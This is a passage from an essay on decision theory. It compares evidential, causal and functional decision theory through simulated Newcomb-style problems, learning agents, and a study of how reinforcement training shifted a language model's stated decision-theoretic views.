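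He illustrates what varying the act means with a version of the problem from the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a psychologist offers you a $1,000 bill. The previous Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill. Refusing it on Monday doesn't affect the deposit, but adopting, before Friday, a theory that recommends refusal might have affected it.

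The observed comparison is a separate experiment for followers of EDT. The experimenter records the average return from each act and controls only for factors that the act gives no evidence about, so the forecast can vary with the choice. Greene calls such an experiment nonstandard because it measures a correlation rather than an effect, but he doubts that followers of EDT would mind.

Greene takes the idea of judging rules by their results from the economist Thomas Schelling. In Schelling's example, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. According to Greene, standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either word, so players who followed it would pick at random and match half the time. Most people say "heads" and do better. Schelling concluded that the best rule people can find is a rational one, whatever its rationale. The example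 is persuasive, but it doesn't help decide whether acts or theories should be the independent variable, because saying "heads" is also the better act when most partners say "heads".

Greene thinks the largest obstacle to his approach is an objection about beliefs. Most decision theorists define a decision problem by what the agent believes, not by her actual situation, and it is unclear how anyone could experiment on a point of view. His answer, which he calls the *idealised experimental resolution*, is the imagined situation described earlier, in which the agent's probabilities match the objective chances. If a player is 90 percent confident in the predictor, the programmer writes 0.9 in step 2. Differences in winnings then come from the act or theory under study, not from mistaken beliefs.

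Some cases can't easily be handled this way. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether you will travel to Damascus or Aleppo and waits for you there. Once you lean towards Damascus, you have reason to expect Death there, so Aleppo looks safer, but leaning towards Aleppo gives you the same reason to switch back. An experimenter who wants to compare the two acts can't set Death's location to match your beliefs, because your beliefs keep changing. Comparing theories is easier, since the experimenter only needs to see what happens to the people who follow each one. If Death is almost never wrong, nearly everyone dies whatever their theory, and if one city is more pleasant, the best theory is the one whose followers go there.

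Greene replies that a few unresolvable cases should not affect our judgement of the rest. We may need a special principle for gambles with unknown probabilities, but not when the probabilities are known. This reply seems fair for Newcomb's problem, where the only probability needed is the predictor's accuracy.

A theorist could make any decision theory win a simulation by writing a program that pays that theory's followers. Greene rules this out by requiring that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. He calls cases that meet this requirement *theory-extensional*. A demon that kills followers of CDT does not count against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who receives a flu treatment does not discredit the treatment.

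Newcomb's problem passes the test because step 3 refers only to the predicted act. If a follower of CDT were going to take one box by mistake, and the predictor foresaw this, the follower would find the million like anyone else.

Greene also starts the experiment at the point where the agent could adopt the decision theory, because it is meant to measure that theory's effects. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, her theory cannot causally affect the forecast, and an experiment that started before the forecast would measure the effects of whatever produced her. In the program, the boxes would then be filled before step 1. Changing a player's rule would not change the contents, so two-boxing would earn $1,000 more. A follower of FDT would still take one box if the forecast came from an accurate model of her decision procedure, because she counts the forecast as depending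 on that procedure's output regardless of when the predictor made it.

Running the program cannot show that theories are the right thing to vary. Greene's reason for varying them is that it would be odd for an agent's rationality to hold her back. This assumes a link between wealth and rationality that followers of CDT dispute.

### The transparent boxes

In the transparent version, the predictor predicts what each player would do if they saw that both boxes were full. Half of the players follow the rule "leave the $1,000 if the other box is full, and otherwise take it". The other half always take both boxes.

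| Rule | Players who see a full box | Players who see an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 if the other box is full | 4,500 win $1,000,000 | 500 win $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Always take both | 500 win $1,001,000 | 4,500 win $1,000 | $101,000 |

When rules are compared, leaving the $1,000 earns $799,100 more on average than taking both. With a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate averages of $990,010 for the rule of leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for the rule of taking both. When acts are compared, taking both still earns $1,000 more, because the contents are already in view.

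The observed comparison depends on whether the programmer sorts the players by what they saw. If she does not, the 4,500 players who took one box average $1,000,000 and the 5,500 who took both average about $91,900. The second average is so low because most of those players saw an empty box. A player who can see the million should compare herself with others who saw it. Among them, one-boxers have $1,000,000 and two-boxers have $1,001,000, so the comparison favours taking both by $1,000. EDT uses these sorted figures because it takes into account everything the player knows.

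### The smoking lesion

Suppose that 5,000 people in a population of 10,000 have the lesion. Of those with it, 80 percent smoke and 90 percent get cancer. Of those without it, 20 percent smoke and 10 percent get cancer. Smoking itself has no effect on cancer.

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 4,000 | 3,600 | 1,000 | 900 |
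| No lesion | 1,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 400 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,700 (74%) | 5,000 | 1,300 (26%) |

A survey of this population would show that smokers get cancer nearly three times as often as non-smokers. Yet the same 5,000 people, 4,500 with the lesion and 500 without it, get cancer whether the programmer makes everyone smoke or makes everyone abstain. Giving everybody the rule "smoke" or the rule "abstain" doesn't change the cancer rate either, because neither the rule nor the act affects the lesion.

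If the pleasure of smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −10, smokers average 1 − 7.4 = −6.4 and non-smokers average −2.6. Abstaining therefore comes out ahead by 3.8 in the observed comparison. In both the act and rule comparisons, smoking comes out ahead by 1, the value of the pleasure.

| | Observed comparison | Act comparison | Rule comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box, by $799,000 | Both, by $1,000 | One box, by $799,000 |
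| Transparent boxes, on seeing both full | Both, by $1,000 | Both, by $1,000 | One box, by $799,100 |
| Smoking lesion | Abstain, by 3.8 | Smoke, by 1 | Smoke, by 1 |

The columns give, from left to right, the advice of EDT, CDT and FDT in these cases. Followers of CDT often object that one-boxing is like giving up the harmless pleasure of smoking because of a lesion. The table shows that someone who relies on the rule comparison can take one box and still smoke.

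Most theorists treat smoking as the intuitive answer. Greene thinks his approach gives a better reason for it, which is that abstaining prevents the pleasure of smoking but not cancer. He adds to the usual story that the smoker must believe her *decision theory*, like her decision, has no effect on whether she has the lesion. Otherwise, he says, the case would be a classic Newcomb problem.

### Putting the decision rule into a causal graph

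These programs are close to what statisticians call structural equation models. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses such models to define the theories precisely. Each variable's value is set by an equation from its causes and an "error term", which stands for all the influences that the model leaves out. An agent is one complete set of error terms, much as a player in the program is one set of random draws. To work out what would happen if an agent smoked, the theorist deletes the equation for smoking, sets smoking to "yes", and recalculates everything that depends on it.

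Sjölander complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He therefore adds a variable for the agent's decision theory and makes a rule comparison, measuring a theory by the results of imposing it on a whole population, as education or public policy might. A separate variable holds the agent's own model of the world, so a theorist can ask how well a theory serves people with false beliefs, which Greene excludes by idealisation.

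MacDermott and colleagues draw the same idea as a graph with an extra node for the decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one path of arrows leads from the rule to the act and then to the winnings. A second path leads from the rule to the predictor's method, then to the forecast, and then to the winnings. Without the extra node, the graph would need another explanation for the match between act and forecast, such as an unexplained "predisposition" that causes both.

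Write U for the winnings, D for the act, R for the rule and O for whatever the agent has observed. The notation do(D = d) means that somebody sets D to d from outside, while D = d alone means that we learn its value. The three theories then maximise different quantities:

| Theory | Expected value of | What happens to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | U given D = d and O | Learning the act is evidence about the rule, and so about the forecast |
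| CDT | U given do(D = d) and O | Setting the act cuts the arrow from the rule, so the forecast stays as it was |
| FDT | U given do(R = r) | Setting the rule changes the forecast as well as the act |

When the boxes are transparent, the graph gains an arrow from the forecast to the act, because the player sees the result of the forecast before choosing. EDT's calculation includes that observation in O, which blocks the path from the act back to the forecast. FDT's calculation leaves O out, so the path from the rule through the forecast remains open. In the smoking lesion problem, arrows run from the lesion to smoking and to cancer. No arrow runs from the rule or the act to the lesion, so intervening on either doesn't change the cancer rate.

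The graph also shows what data each comparison needs. According to MacDermott and colleagues, a researcher can estimate EDT's quantity by watching similar agents choose. To estimate CDT's quantity, she would have to assign acts at random in a way the predictor could not foresee. To study the effects of rules, she would assign the rules at random instead.

That last experiment doesn't always measure what a follower of FDT wants to know. When two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, assigning a rule could mean changing one copy or changing the source code they share. MacDermott and colleagues draw a separate graph for each reading. Whoever writes the simulation has to choose one, and defecting has the higher payoff if only one copy changes, while cooperating does if the shared code changes.

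Step 1 of the program also simplifies by assigning rules at random. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), players choose their rules based on the game and one another's rules, so arrows also lead *into* the rule nodes. Assigning a rule from outside cuts those arrows, which is harmless here but would defeat the purpose of a simulation in which agents adapt.

### Whether a simulation adds to its assumptions

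In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue that a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers as the program above does, is a very long inference. They recognise only two ways such a method could give us knowledge of the world: discovery, which requires observing the world, and inference, which transforms what we already know or assume. On their view, it is a mistake to treat 10,000 simulated games as 10,000 pieces of evidence.

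Nobody can deduce what the next random number will be, which seems to count against them, but they reply that a good simulation is designed so that the individual draws hardly matter. In one example, they estimate π/4, which is about 0.785398, by averaging a formula over random points. With 10,000 points they obtained 0.785052 from one starting value and 0.787492 from another. Any source with the right distribution, such as a roulette wheel or a Geiger counter, could have supplied the numbers just as well, so the simulation doesn't reveal anything about the source.

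On their account, the complete argument consists of the computer's calculation and a separate argument that the result means what the researcher takes it to mean. The second argument might be, for example, that an average over 10,000 random draws is very probably close to the true value.

Some philosophers classify these simulations as experiments or as something in between, partly because a programmer can manipulate the starting conditions while holding other conditions fixed. Beisbart and Norton reply that she manipulates them only in a model. This seems right for Newcomb's problem. The programmer set the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs herself, so she can't learn from the output whether any real predictor is that accurate. In the terms used earlier, her learning is understanding-based.

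Some tests run on a computer are experiments rather than inferences, however. When Kundu and colleagues asked language models to play against similar agents, nobody had written the models' answers into the set-up, so the researchers had to observe them.

A simulation can be an argument and still be useful, because people often don't know what follows from their own assumptions. *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (Beisbart, 2012) offers the argument view as an explanation of how simulations teach us something new. We learn little from the five-step program because anyone can work out the averages on paper.

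Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, had already defended the same view of thought experiments in science, calling them "merely picturesque argumentation". He supports it with a thought experiment that goes wrong. Somebody cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of the same size, and sends the rod gliding towards the slot at an angle. According to special relativity, moving objects shorten in the direction of motion. Measured from the plate, the rod is shorter than the slot and passes through, but measured from the rod, the slot is shorter and the rod should get stuck. Both can't be true, so the shortening may seem unreal.

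Norton writes the case out as a numbered argument and shows that the false premise is that the rod and slot are parallel from both points of view. If they are parallel from one point of view, they are tilted from the other, and the rod passes through the slot either way.

Nitsche and Rodrigues dispute his account of how thought experiments work, arguing that a person who learns something from one has hardly carried out an argument. Even if this is true of human thinking, it has little force against the argument view of simulations, because a patient reader could check a program line by line and its output does not depend on anyone's imagination.

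Norton holds that a thought experiment is good because of its logical form. Stuart (2016), in *Norton and the logic of thought experiments*, replies that by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense. He recommends evaluating thought experiments more as we evaluate laboratory experiments. One can accept much of this and still regard simulations as arguments, since a program can be free of errors and still have assumptions that nobody has checked. The comparison with laboratory experiments is also useful in practice because it suggests control runs.

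*Unfolding in the Empirical Sciences* is more conciliatory, arguing that experiments, simulations and thought experiments can all answer the same question when they are used to "unfold" the content of a well-described scenario, though by different processes. Greene cites this work for his claim that real and imagined experiments share a function. His claim is reasonable as long as the scenario already contains the answer. The description of Newcomb's problem contains the averages but doesn't specify which comparison to use.

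### What running the program can settle

The simplest disputes a simulation can settle are about arithmetic. If someone claims that one-boxers average $950,000 against a predictor with 90 percent accuracy, a run will show the error. The programmer should also check her code by setting the accuracy to 0.5. All three comparisons should then favour two-boxing by only $1,000, so a large advantage for either choice would mean there is a bug. Even with correct code, the gap between the averages in a single run with 10,000 players would typically differ from $1,000 by about $10,000.

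Writing the program can also show that a description is inconsistent. For example, the player mentioned earlier faces transparent boxes and takes one only when the million is missing. If the predictor forecasts her act, the programmer needs the act to calculate the forecast and the forecast to calculate the act. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this loop by making the forecast depend on the player's decision rule, for example on what she would do if she saw a full box.

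A simulation is most helpful for exposing hidden assumptions, because the programmer has to fill gaps that a reader may not notice. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024) illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors. You pick the middle door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens the left door to show a goat. If he was always going to avoid both your door and the car, switching wins two times in three. But if he slipped and opened the left door by accident, switching wins only half the time. People who disagree about the answer may be imagining different hosts, in which case they can settle the dispute by writing down which one they mean.

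The lesion case has a similar gap, since the toy population above doesn't specify why people with the lesion smoke more. Suppose that 90 percent of those with the lesion and 10 percent of the rest feel a craving, and that 87.5 percent of people with the craving smoke, compared with 12.5 percent of those without it. All the earlier totals stay the same, including the cancer rates of 74 and 26 percent. But the cancer rate is now 82 percent for both smokers and non-smokers who have the craving, and 18 percent for both smokers and non-smokers who don't. Someone who has noticed whether she has the craving therefore learns nothing more about her risk from her choice, so EDT also recommends that she smoke, as the tickle defence claims.

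Step 2 of the Newcomb program leaves out how the predictor works. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal argues that this matters as well. He thinks careful intuition should favour taking both boxes if the predictor sorts people into categories and is only moderately accurate, whereas even CDT recommends taking one box if the predictor simulates the player.

Di Lavore and colleagues hope that a formal language can help settle controversies like this one, and they write Newcomb's problem as a program too. Their language has an OBSERVE statement, which discards every case that fails some condition and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It suits the Monty Hall problem, where everyone agrees that the player should update on what the host did. In Newcomb's problem, OBSERVE gives the probability of each forecast given the choice, which is what EDT uses. With their prizes of $1 and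 $10 and a perfect predictor, one-boxing then pays $10 and two-boxing pays $1. A follower of CDT would accept both figures but would write a program that fixes the forecast before varying the choice.

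## Letting agents learn from repeated trials

The players in the programs above never changed their rules. A programmer could instead start them without a rule, let them play thousands of rounds, and see which choice they come to prefer. Some learning methods lead to one-boxing and others to two-boxing. If every learner had ended up taking one box, the trials would seem to have settled on a decision theory without anyone having to argue for it.

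### Repeating what has worked

In a 2018 note, Oesterheld considers a simple method, often called the *law of effect*, in which a learner repeats the act that was followed by high rewards in past problems with a similar structure. He shows that such a learner ends up acting as EDT recommends, and calls the proof trivial.

Suppose a predictor is right about 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers. The learner keeps a running average of its winnings for each act. When it performs an act for the nth time and wins r, it updates that act's average:

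new average = old average + (r − old average) ÷ n.

The learner usually chooses the act with the higher average reward but occasionally tries the other. The average approaches $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. These are the expected values that EDT assigns, because the average reward over the rounds in which the learner performed an act estimates the expected reward given that act. The learner needs no beliefs about predictors or causes.

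It doesn't need many rounds either. After ten tries of each act, luck would typically shift the gap between the average payoffs by about $134,000, much less than the true gap of $799,000.

The occasional tries of the other act are essential, however. Suppose a learner tried each act once and then always chose the one with the higher average. Its single try of one-boxing would have a 10 percent chance of bringing nothing. If that happened, the learner would never take one box again, because two-boxing always brings at least $1,000.

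The learner also needs a way to decide which past problems are similar to the current one. If the boxes are transparent, a learner that kept a separate record of the rounds in which it saw a full box would learn to take both boxes, again as EDT recommends.

Oesterheld offers the result as a way to understand EDT, since people are often surprised to hear the theory described as doing what has worked well. He also thinks it helps predict how simple AI systems will behave. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), basic learning agents played a robot version of Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma, and learned to make the choice with the highest expected utility in both.

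### When the predictor forecasts a policy

Oesterheld later co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which reached a very different result. The paper studies *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that train an agent through rewards, in environments where the reward depends directly on both the act the agent takes and its policy, which is its probability of choosing each act.

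They illustrate this with self-driving cars. Suppose engineers let a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. Careful driving might well do better, because the car has fewer accidents and its journeys are only a little longer. But if the company then makes all its cars careful every day, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of them. The company needed to know about this effect before choosing a policy, but the experiment measured only the effect of driving carefully on a single day.

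Their version of Newcomb's problem has prizes of 10 and 5. If the agent's policy is to one-box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5.

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Average for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

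In every row two-boxing earns 5 more, yet the policy's average is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

Bell and colleagues analyse *value-based* agents, which estimate the expected reward of each act and come to choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent's policy settles and its estimates become accurate, the final policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act it ever selects has the highest expected reward for an agent following that policy. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would earn 15 by taking both boxes. The only ratifiable policy in this game is always two-boxing. An agent that meets the proof's conditions therefore ends up with a policy that earns 5, although always one-boxing would earn 10.

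The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying both acts. An agent that stopped exploring early might one-box forever because it never found out what two-boxing would earn.

An agent that keeps exploring may never settle on one choice. Suppose it has been one-boxing almost every time. On the rare occasions when it takes both boxes, it gets about 15, so it switches to two-boxing. Once it two-boxes almost every time, it gets only about 5, and its old estimate of about 10 for one-boxing can make it switch back.

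Bell and colleagues show that an *epsilon-greedy* agent, a common kind, can't settle on a policy in Death in Damascus. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy agent chooses whichever act currently has the highest estimate, apart from a small chance of trying something else, so it never chooses evenly between the cities and its policy keeps changing.

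Other agents do better because their choice probabilities change smoothly with their estimates. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, these agents reliably learned to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as the randomness in their choices decreased slowly enough. That policy is ratifiable and the best available, so learning doesn't always lead agents away from the best policy, as it can in Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues note that philosophers still dispute whether a rational policy has to be ratifiable.

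### Training a language model against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, tests whether an agent that learns to defect against its copies also comes to believe that defecting is rational. The agent tested was Kimi K2.6, one of the language models that cooperated with sufficiently similar agents in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues.

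The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance of it reading the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a one-day fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector gains 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. In some prompts, the lone defector gains 10. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "defect", but Kimi still reliably recognised the dilemma.

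At each training step, Kimi wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers scored each answer by its average points against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose that 90 percent of a large group cooperate. A cooperator then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points, a defector averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the whole group averages 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more likely. In a group of 16 with these payoffs, each defector scores 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than each cooperator, however many cooperate. If all 16 make the same choice, they score the same and the group has no effect on the model.

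Training converged after 70 steps. In the sample answers about the fair, Kimi held its price at steps 1 and 35, reasoning that its copy would do the same. At step 70 it slashed the price, reasoning that both copies would recognise slashing it as the dominant choice.

When the researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before the training. They also asked it 130 questions about attitudes from the set of Newcomb-like problems that Oesterheld and four co-authors compiled. On 24 of these, Kimi's answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on two it changed the other way. The net change of 22 is about 32 percent of the questions on which Kimi had previously given an answer that only EDT supports. Only three of the 24 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while seven involved a predictor,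 so the change went well beyond the game used in training.

Smaller tests gave a less uniform picture.

| Kimi's answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers CDT to EDT, when told that most users of the forum LessWrong one-box | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Cooperating with a copy is irrational | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

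The last two rows are hard to reconcile, since LessWrong's users mostly favour cooperating with a copy. When the question mentioned the forum, Kimi seemed to reason its way into agreeing with them. These results don't justify concluding that the training gave Kimi a settled belief in CDT.

The researchers say they have shown only that the effect is possible, in a very simple environment designed to make it easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train their products on dilemmas like these. Training with many agents might exert a similar pressure, but it could be much weaker and noisier, and further training might easily reverse the effect.

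In the comments, one reader argued that a model has no single preference among decision theories and tends to give the answer it expects the user to want. Another asked why the questions compared only EDT and CDT when many models favour FDT. Before the training, Kimi had leaned towards FDT and related theories more than EDT, so a move away from "EDT" answers may partly be a move away from FDT.

Another objection is that the prompts promised points, but the training rewarded only scoring above the group's average. If every copy cooperated, none was reinforced for it. Several readers thought FDT would probably also recommend defecting under those terms. One suggested repeating the experiment with a prompt that explains exactly how the training calculates rewards. This would be worth doing because it would help distinguish a change in Kimi's decision theory from a better understanding of its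 real incentives.

### What the learning method credits

Oesterheld's learner one-boxes because the predictor forecasts the act itself, and the learner credits the reward to that act. In most of the rounds where the learner one-boxed, the predictor had therefore foreseen it and filled the box.

In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor forecasts the policy, but the learner still credits the reward to the act. While the policy stays the same, the act is a random draw that gives no further evidence about what is in the box. The draw works like the coin in the randomised trial described earlier, so two-boxing earns more than one-boxing by the value of the small prize.

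One reader of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* gives a formula that makes this easy to see. Let p be the probability that a policy one-boxes, and let x be 1 if the agent actually one-boxes in a given round and 0 if it two-boxes. The reward is

10p − x.

The training method used on Kimi compares many choices made under one policy. They all share the same p, so the two-boxing choices always score 1 more than the one-boxing ones, and each update lowers p. The average reward for a policy is 10p − p = 9p, so the agent's winnings fall as it learns.

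Now suppose the programmer makes many slightly different versions of the agent, each with its own p, and keeps those with the highest total winnings. A version with p = 0.8 averages 7.2 and one with p = 0.2 averages 1.8, so selection raises p and the agents come to one-box. The reader who gave the formula suggests using evolutionary algorithms to get this result.

Albert and Heiner (2003) reach a similar conclusion about selection modelled on biological evolution in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*. They compare players who take their own predictability into account, and so one-box, with players who ignore it and two-box. Given that the players are predictable, evolution favours the one-boxers.

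Selecting whole policies can produce behaviour that EDT rejects. With transparent boxes, the policy of leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box earns far more than always taking both, so selection would favour it, as FDT does. Another reader makes the same point using the example of a driver who rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once she is safe. A traveller who follows EDT doesn't pay, because once she is safe, paying is no longer evidence that she will be rescued. An evolutionary method that rewarded survival would probably produce travellers who pay.

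Commenters also disagree about what to call the method that leads to two-boxing. One considers it a form of EDT with a tickle defence, since a learner that already knows p gains no further evidence from its act. His opponent calls it CDT and suspects that they disagree mostly about terminology. Running the agent again would not settle this, because they agree about what it learns to do.

### From what agents learn to what is rational

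Learners can reach opposite choices in the same game, depending on whether the learning method assigns credit to acts or to whole policies. The fact that experience leads agents to a choice therefore doesn't show that the choice is rational. Someone who uses learning to defend a choice needs a reason to prefer the method that produces it, and to give that reason they will have to address the original question of what to hold fixed.

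One reader thought the falling rewards showed that Kimi's training had gone badly wrong, like a method that teaches an agent to pull the worse of two levers. The researchers replied that the trained policy would do better than the original against the same opponent, scoring 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Both are right about the scores, but the reader compares a world of cooperating copies with a world of defecting ones, as in FDT, while the researchers hold the opponent's choice fixed, as in CDT.

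The designer can also change the outcome by changing what the agent is rewarded for. If each copy received the pair's combined points, cooperating would add a point whatever the other copy did, and both kinds of learning would favour it. This is a sensible way to train agents that have to work together, but such agents, like the twins who care about each other, are no longer playing the original dilemma.

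Oesterheld (2019) examines a related case, in which an agent tries to maximise a score from an overseer. Suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes, and scores the choice by its expected value. An overseer who follows EDT will score one-boxing higher, and one who follows CDT will score two-boxing higher. The agent will choose accordingly, even if its own decision theory is different. But if the overseer opens the box and scores the actual winnings, the agent faces Newcomb's problem again, and its choice depends on its own theory. Oesterheld shows when the agent's behaviour follows the overseer's theory and when it follows the agent's own. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could easily attribute the overseer's theory to the agent.

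Learning can also lead to a choice that most theorists consider a mistake. Suppose a learner in the smoking lesion problem lives many lives, and whether it has the lesion is decided at random in each one. If the lesion makes it more likely to smoke, as in the population simulated earlier, the lives in which it smokes will go worse on average than the others. A learner that repeats what has worked would therefore try to give up smoking, even though smoking is pleasant and harmless in this problem. If its lesion status were the same in every life, it would find smoking better, because its record would no longer mix lives with the lesion and lives without it.

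Repetition changes Newcomb's problem too. Suppose a predictor forecasts that you will do whatever you did last time. Taking one box today costs you $1,000 but puts $1,000,000 in tomorrow's box. A follower of CDT will therefore take one box in every round until the last, when she will take both. She one-boxes because her choice affects later predictions, and a single game has no later predictions. If a learner one-boxes over a long series of games, we can't infer that one-boxing is right in a single game unless we rule out this explanation.

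An experimenter could rule this out by using a new predictor each round, one that examines the agent but knows nothing about its earlier choices or rewards. Even then, the agent's history would explain why it one-boxes but wouldn't show that it should. A follower of CDT could accept that an agent with this history will probably find the opaque box full, and still say that it would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

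Defenders of learning can reasonably reply that if a rule never pays, however we assign credit for the winnings, anyone who recommends it should explain why. This test should count only feedback that matches the actual winnings, because a designer could reinforce any rule by paying extra for it. One-boxing against a predictor that tosses a coin, for example, fails under every learning method. But none of the three theories recommends it, so the test doesn't count against any of them.

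## Judging a theory by how rich its followers become

Learning methods differ in what they credit for the million dollars, but nobody disputes that one-boxers usually get it and two-boxers usually don't. One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers call the serious version the why-ain'cha-rich argument, which is that CDT must be wrong because its followers foreseeably end up poorer.

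### From "richer" to "rational"

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend the argument against a supposed counterexample. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in four steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, people who one-box average more than people who two-box.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
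4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Both camps accept the averages, but "does better" is ambiguous in the same way as "get rich" was earlier. If it only compares people who one-box with people who two-box, the conclusion also needs the principle that the rational act is the one whose takers predictably earn more on average. Nothing in the four steps supports this principle, and followers of CDT reject it.

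Wells thinks one-boxers should present the argument as an inference to the best explanation instead. Followers of EDT end up richer, and the best explanation is supposedly that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't. This version fails if two-boxers have a better explanation of the difference in wealth.

### The two-boxer's explanation

Since at least 1981, two-boxers have had an explanation for why one-boxers end up richer. Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. A two-boxer facing an empty box could have $1,000 or nothing, and took the $1,000. A one-boxer facing a full box could have $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and took the smaller amount. On this account, one-boxers are rich because the predictor put more money in front of them.

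Lewis quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's conclusion that if a good predictor richly rewards those it expects to choose irrationally, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded", since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

Could a predictor do the same to followers of EDT? Lewis tries to imagine one that leaves a million whenever it predicts the choice that EDT counts as irrational, and he finds that the story contradicts itself. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one box if the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. There are three possibilities:

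- If the gap is larger than 0.001, EDT counts two-boxing as irrational. The predictor would then reward two-boxing, so the million would be much more likely given two-boxing.
- If the gap is smaller than 0.001, EDT counts one-boxing as irrational. The predictor would then reward one-boxing, and the gap would be close to 1.
- If the gap is exactly 0.001, EDT counts neither choice as irrational. The predictor would then never leave a million, and there would be no gap.

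A follower of EDT therefore can't expect, while she is choosing, that riches will come with the irrational choice and not the rational one. Lewis regretted this result and called the debate a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. The result does little to support EDT, however, because by the theory's own standard of expectation, its followers could hardly expect a better outcome from any choice it counts as irrational.

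### Rewarding a choice rather than a way of thinking

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky denies that the predictor favours irrational people. He contrasts it with a being that rewards everyone born with a certain gene, and with one that rewards people who describe their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order. The second being gives nothing to someone who makes the same choice for another reason, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however they arrive at that choice. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice, because she could make that choice herself.

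His essay quotes a reply from James Joyce, who imagines two people facing his version of the problem with the $1,000 bill. Irene refuses the bill and finds a million in her account, while Rachel takes it and finds nothing more. Rachel can admit to wishing she were the kind of person who refuses, since the psychologist would then have deposited the million. But Joyce thinks she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of Irene's choice.

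Yudkowsky is right that the problem isn't rigged against CDT, and it passes Greene's test for the same reason. But this doesn't refute Joyce. The psychologist paid for a *predicted* refusal, and if Rachel had refused the bill with nothing in her account, she would have lost $1,000. Yudkowsky can say that she could have had Irene's money by choosing as Irene did only if he lets the prediction vary with the choice, and followers of CDT hold the prediction fixed.

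In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) questions Lewis's reply that two-boxers lacked the opportunity to be rich. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person does something for her own reasons, but somebody else would have made her do it if she had been inclined not to. Many philosophers say that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't also use Lewis's reply. The objection doesn't apply to two-boxers who think that she did have an opportunity to do otherwise.

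### Rewarding people for having blue eyes

Wells supports Lewis's explanation with a parody called Bluecomb, which uses the same boxes, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the player has blue eyes. A blue-eyed player who takes one box every month will become far richer than a green-eyed player who takes both, even though he gives up $1,000 each time. If one-boxers in this game tend to have blue eyes, an "insane" theory that recommends one-boxing will have richer followers than a sane theory that recommends two-boxing, but nobody would infer that the insane theory is right. Wells thinks that whatever the predictor detects in the brains of one-boxers plays the same role in Newcomb's problem as blue eyes do in Bluecomb.

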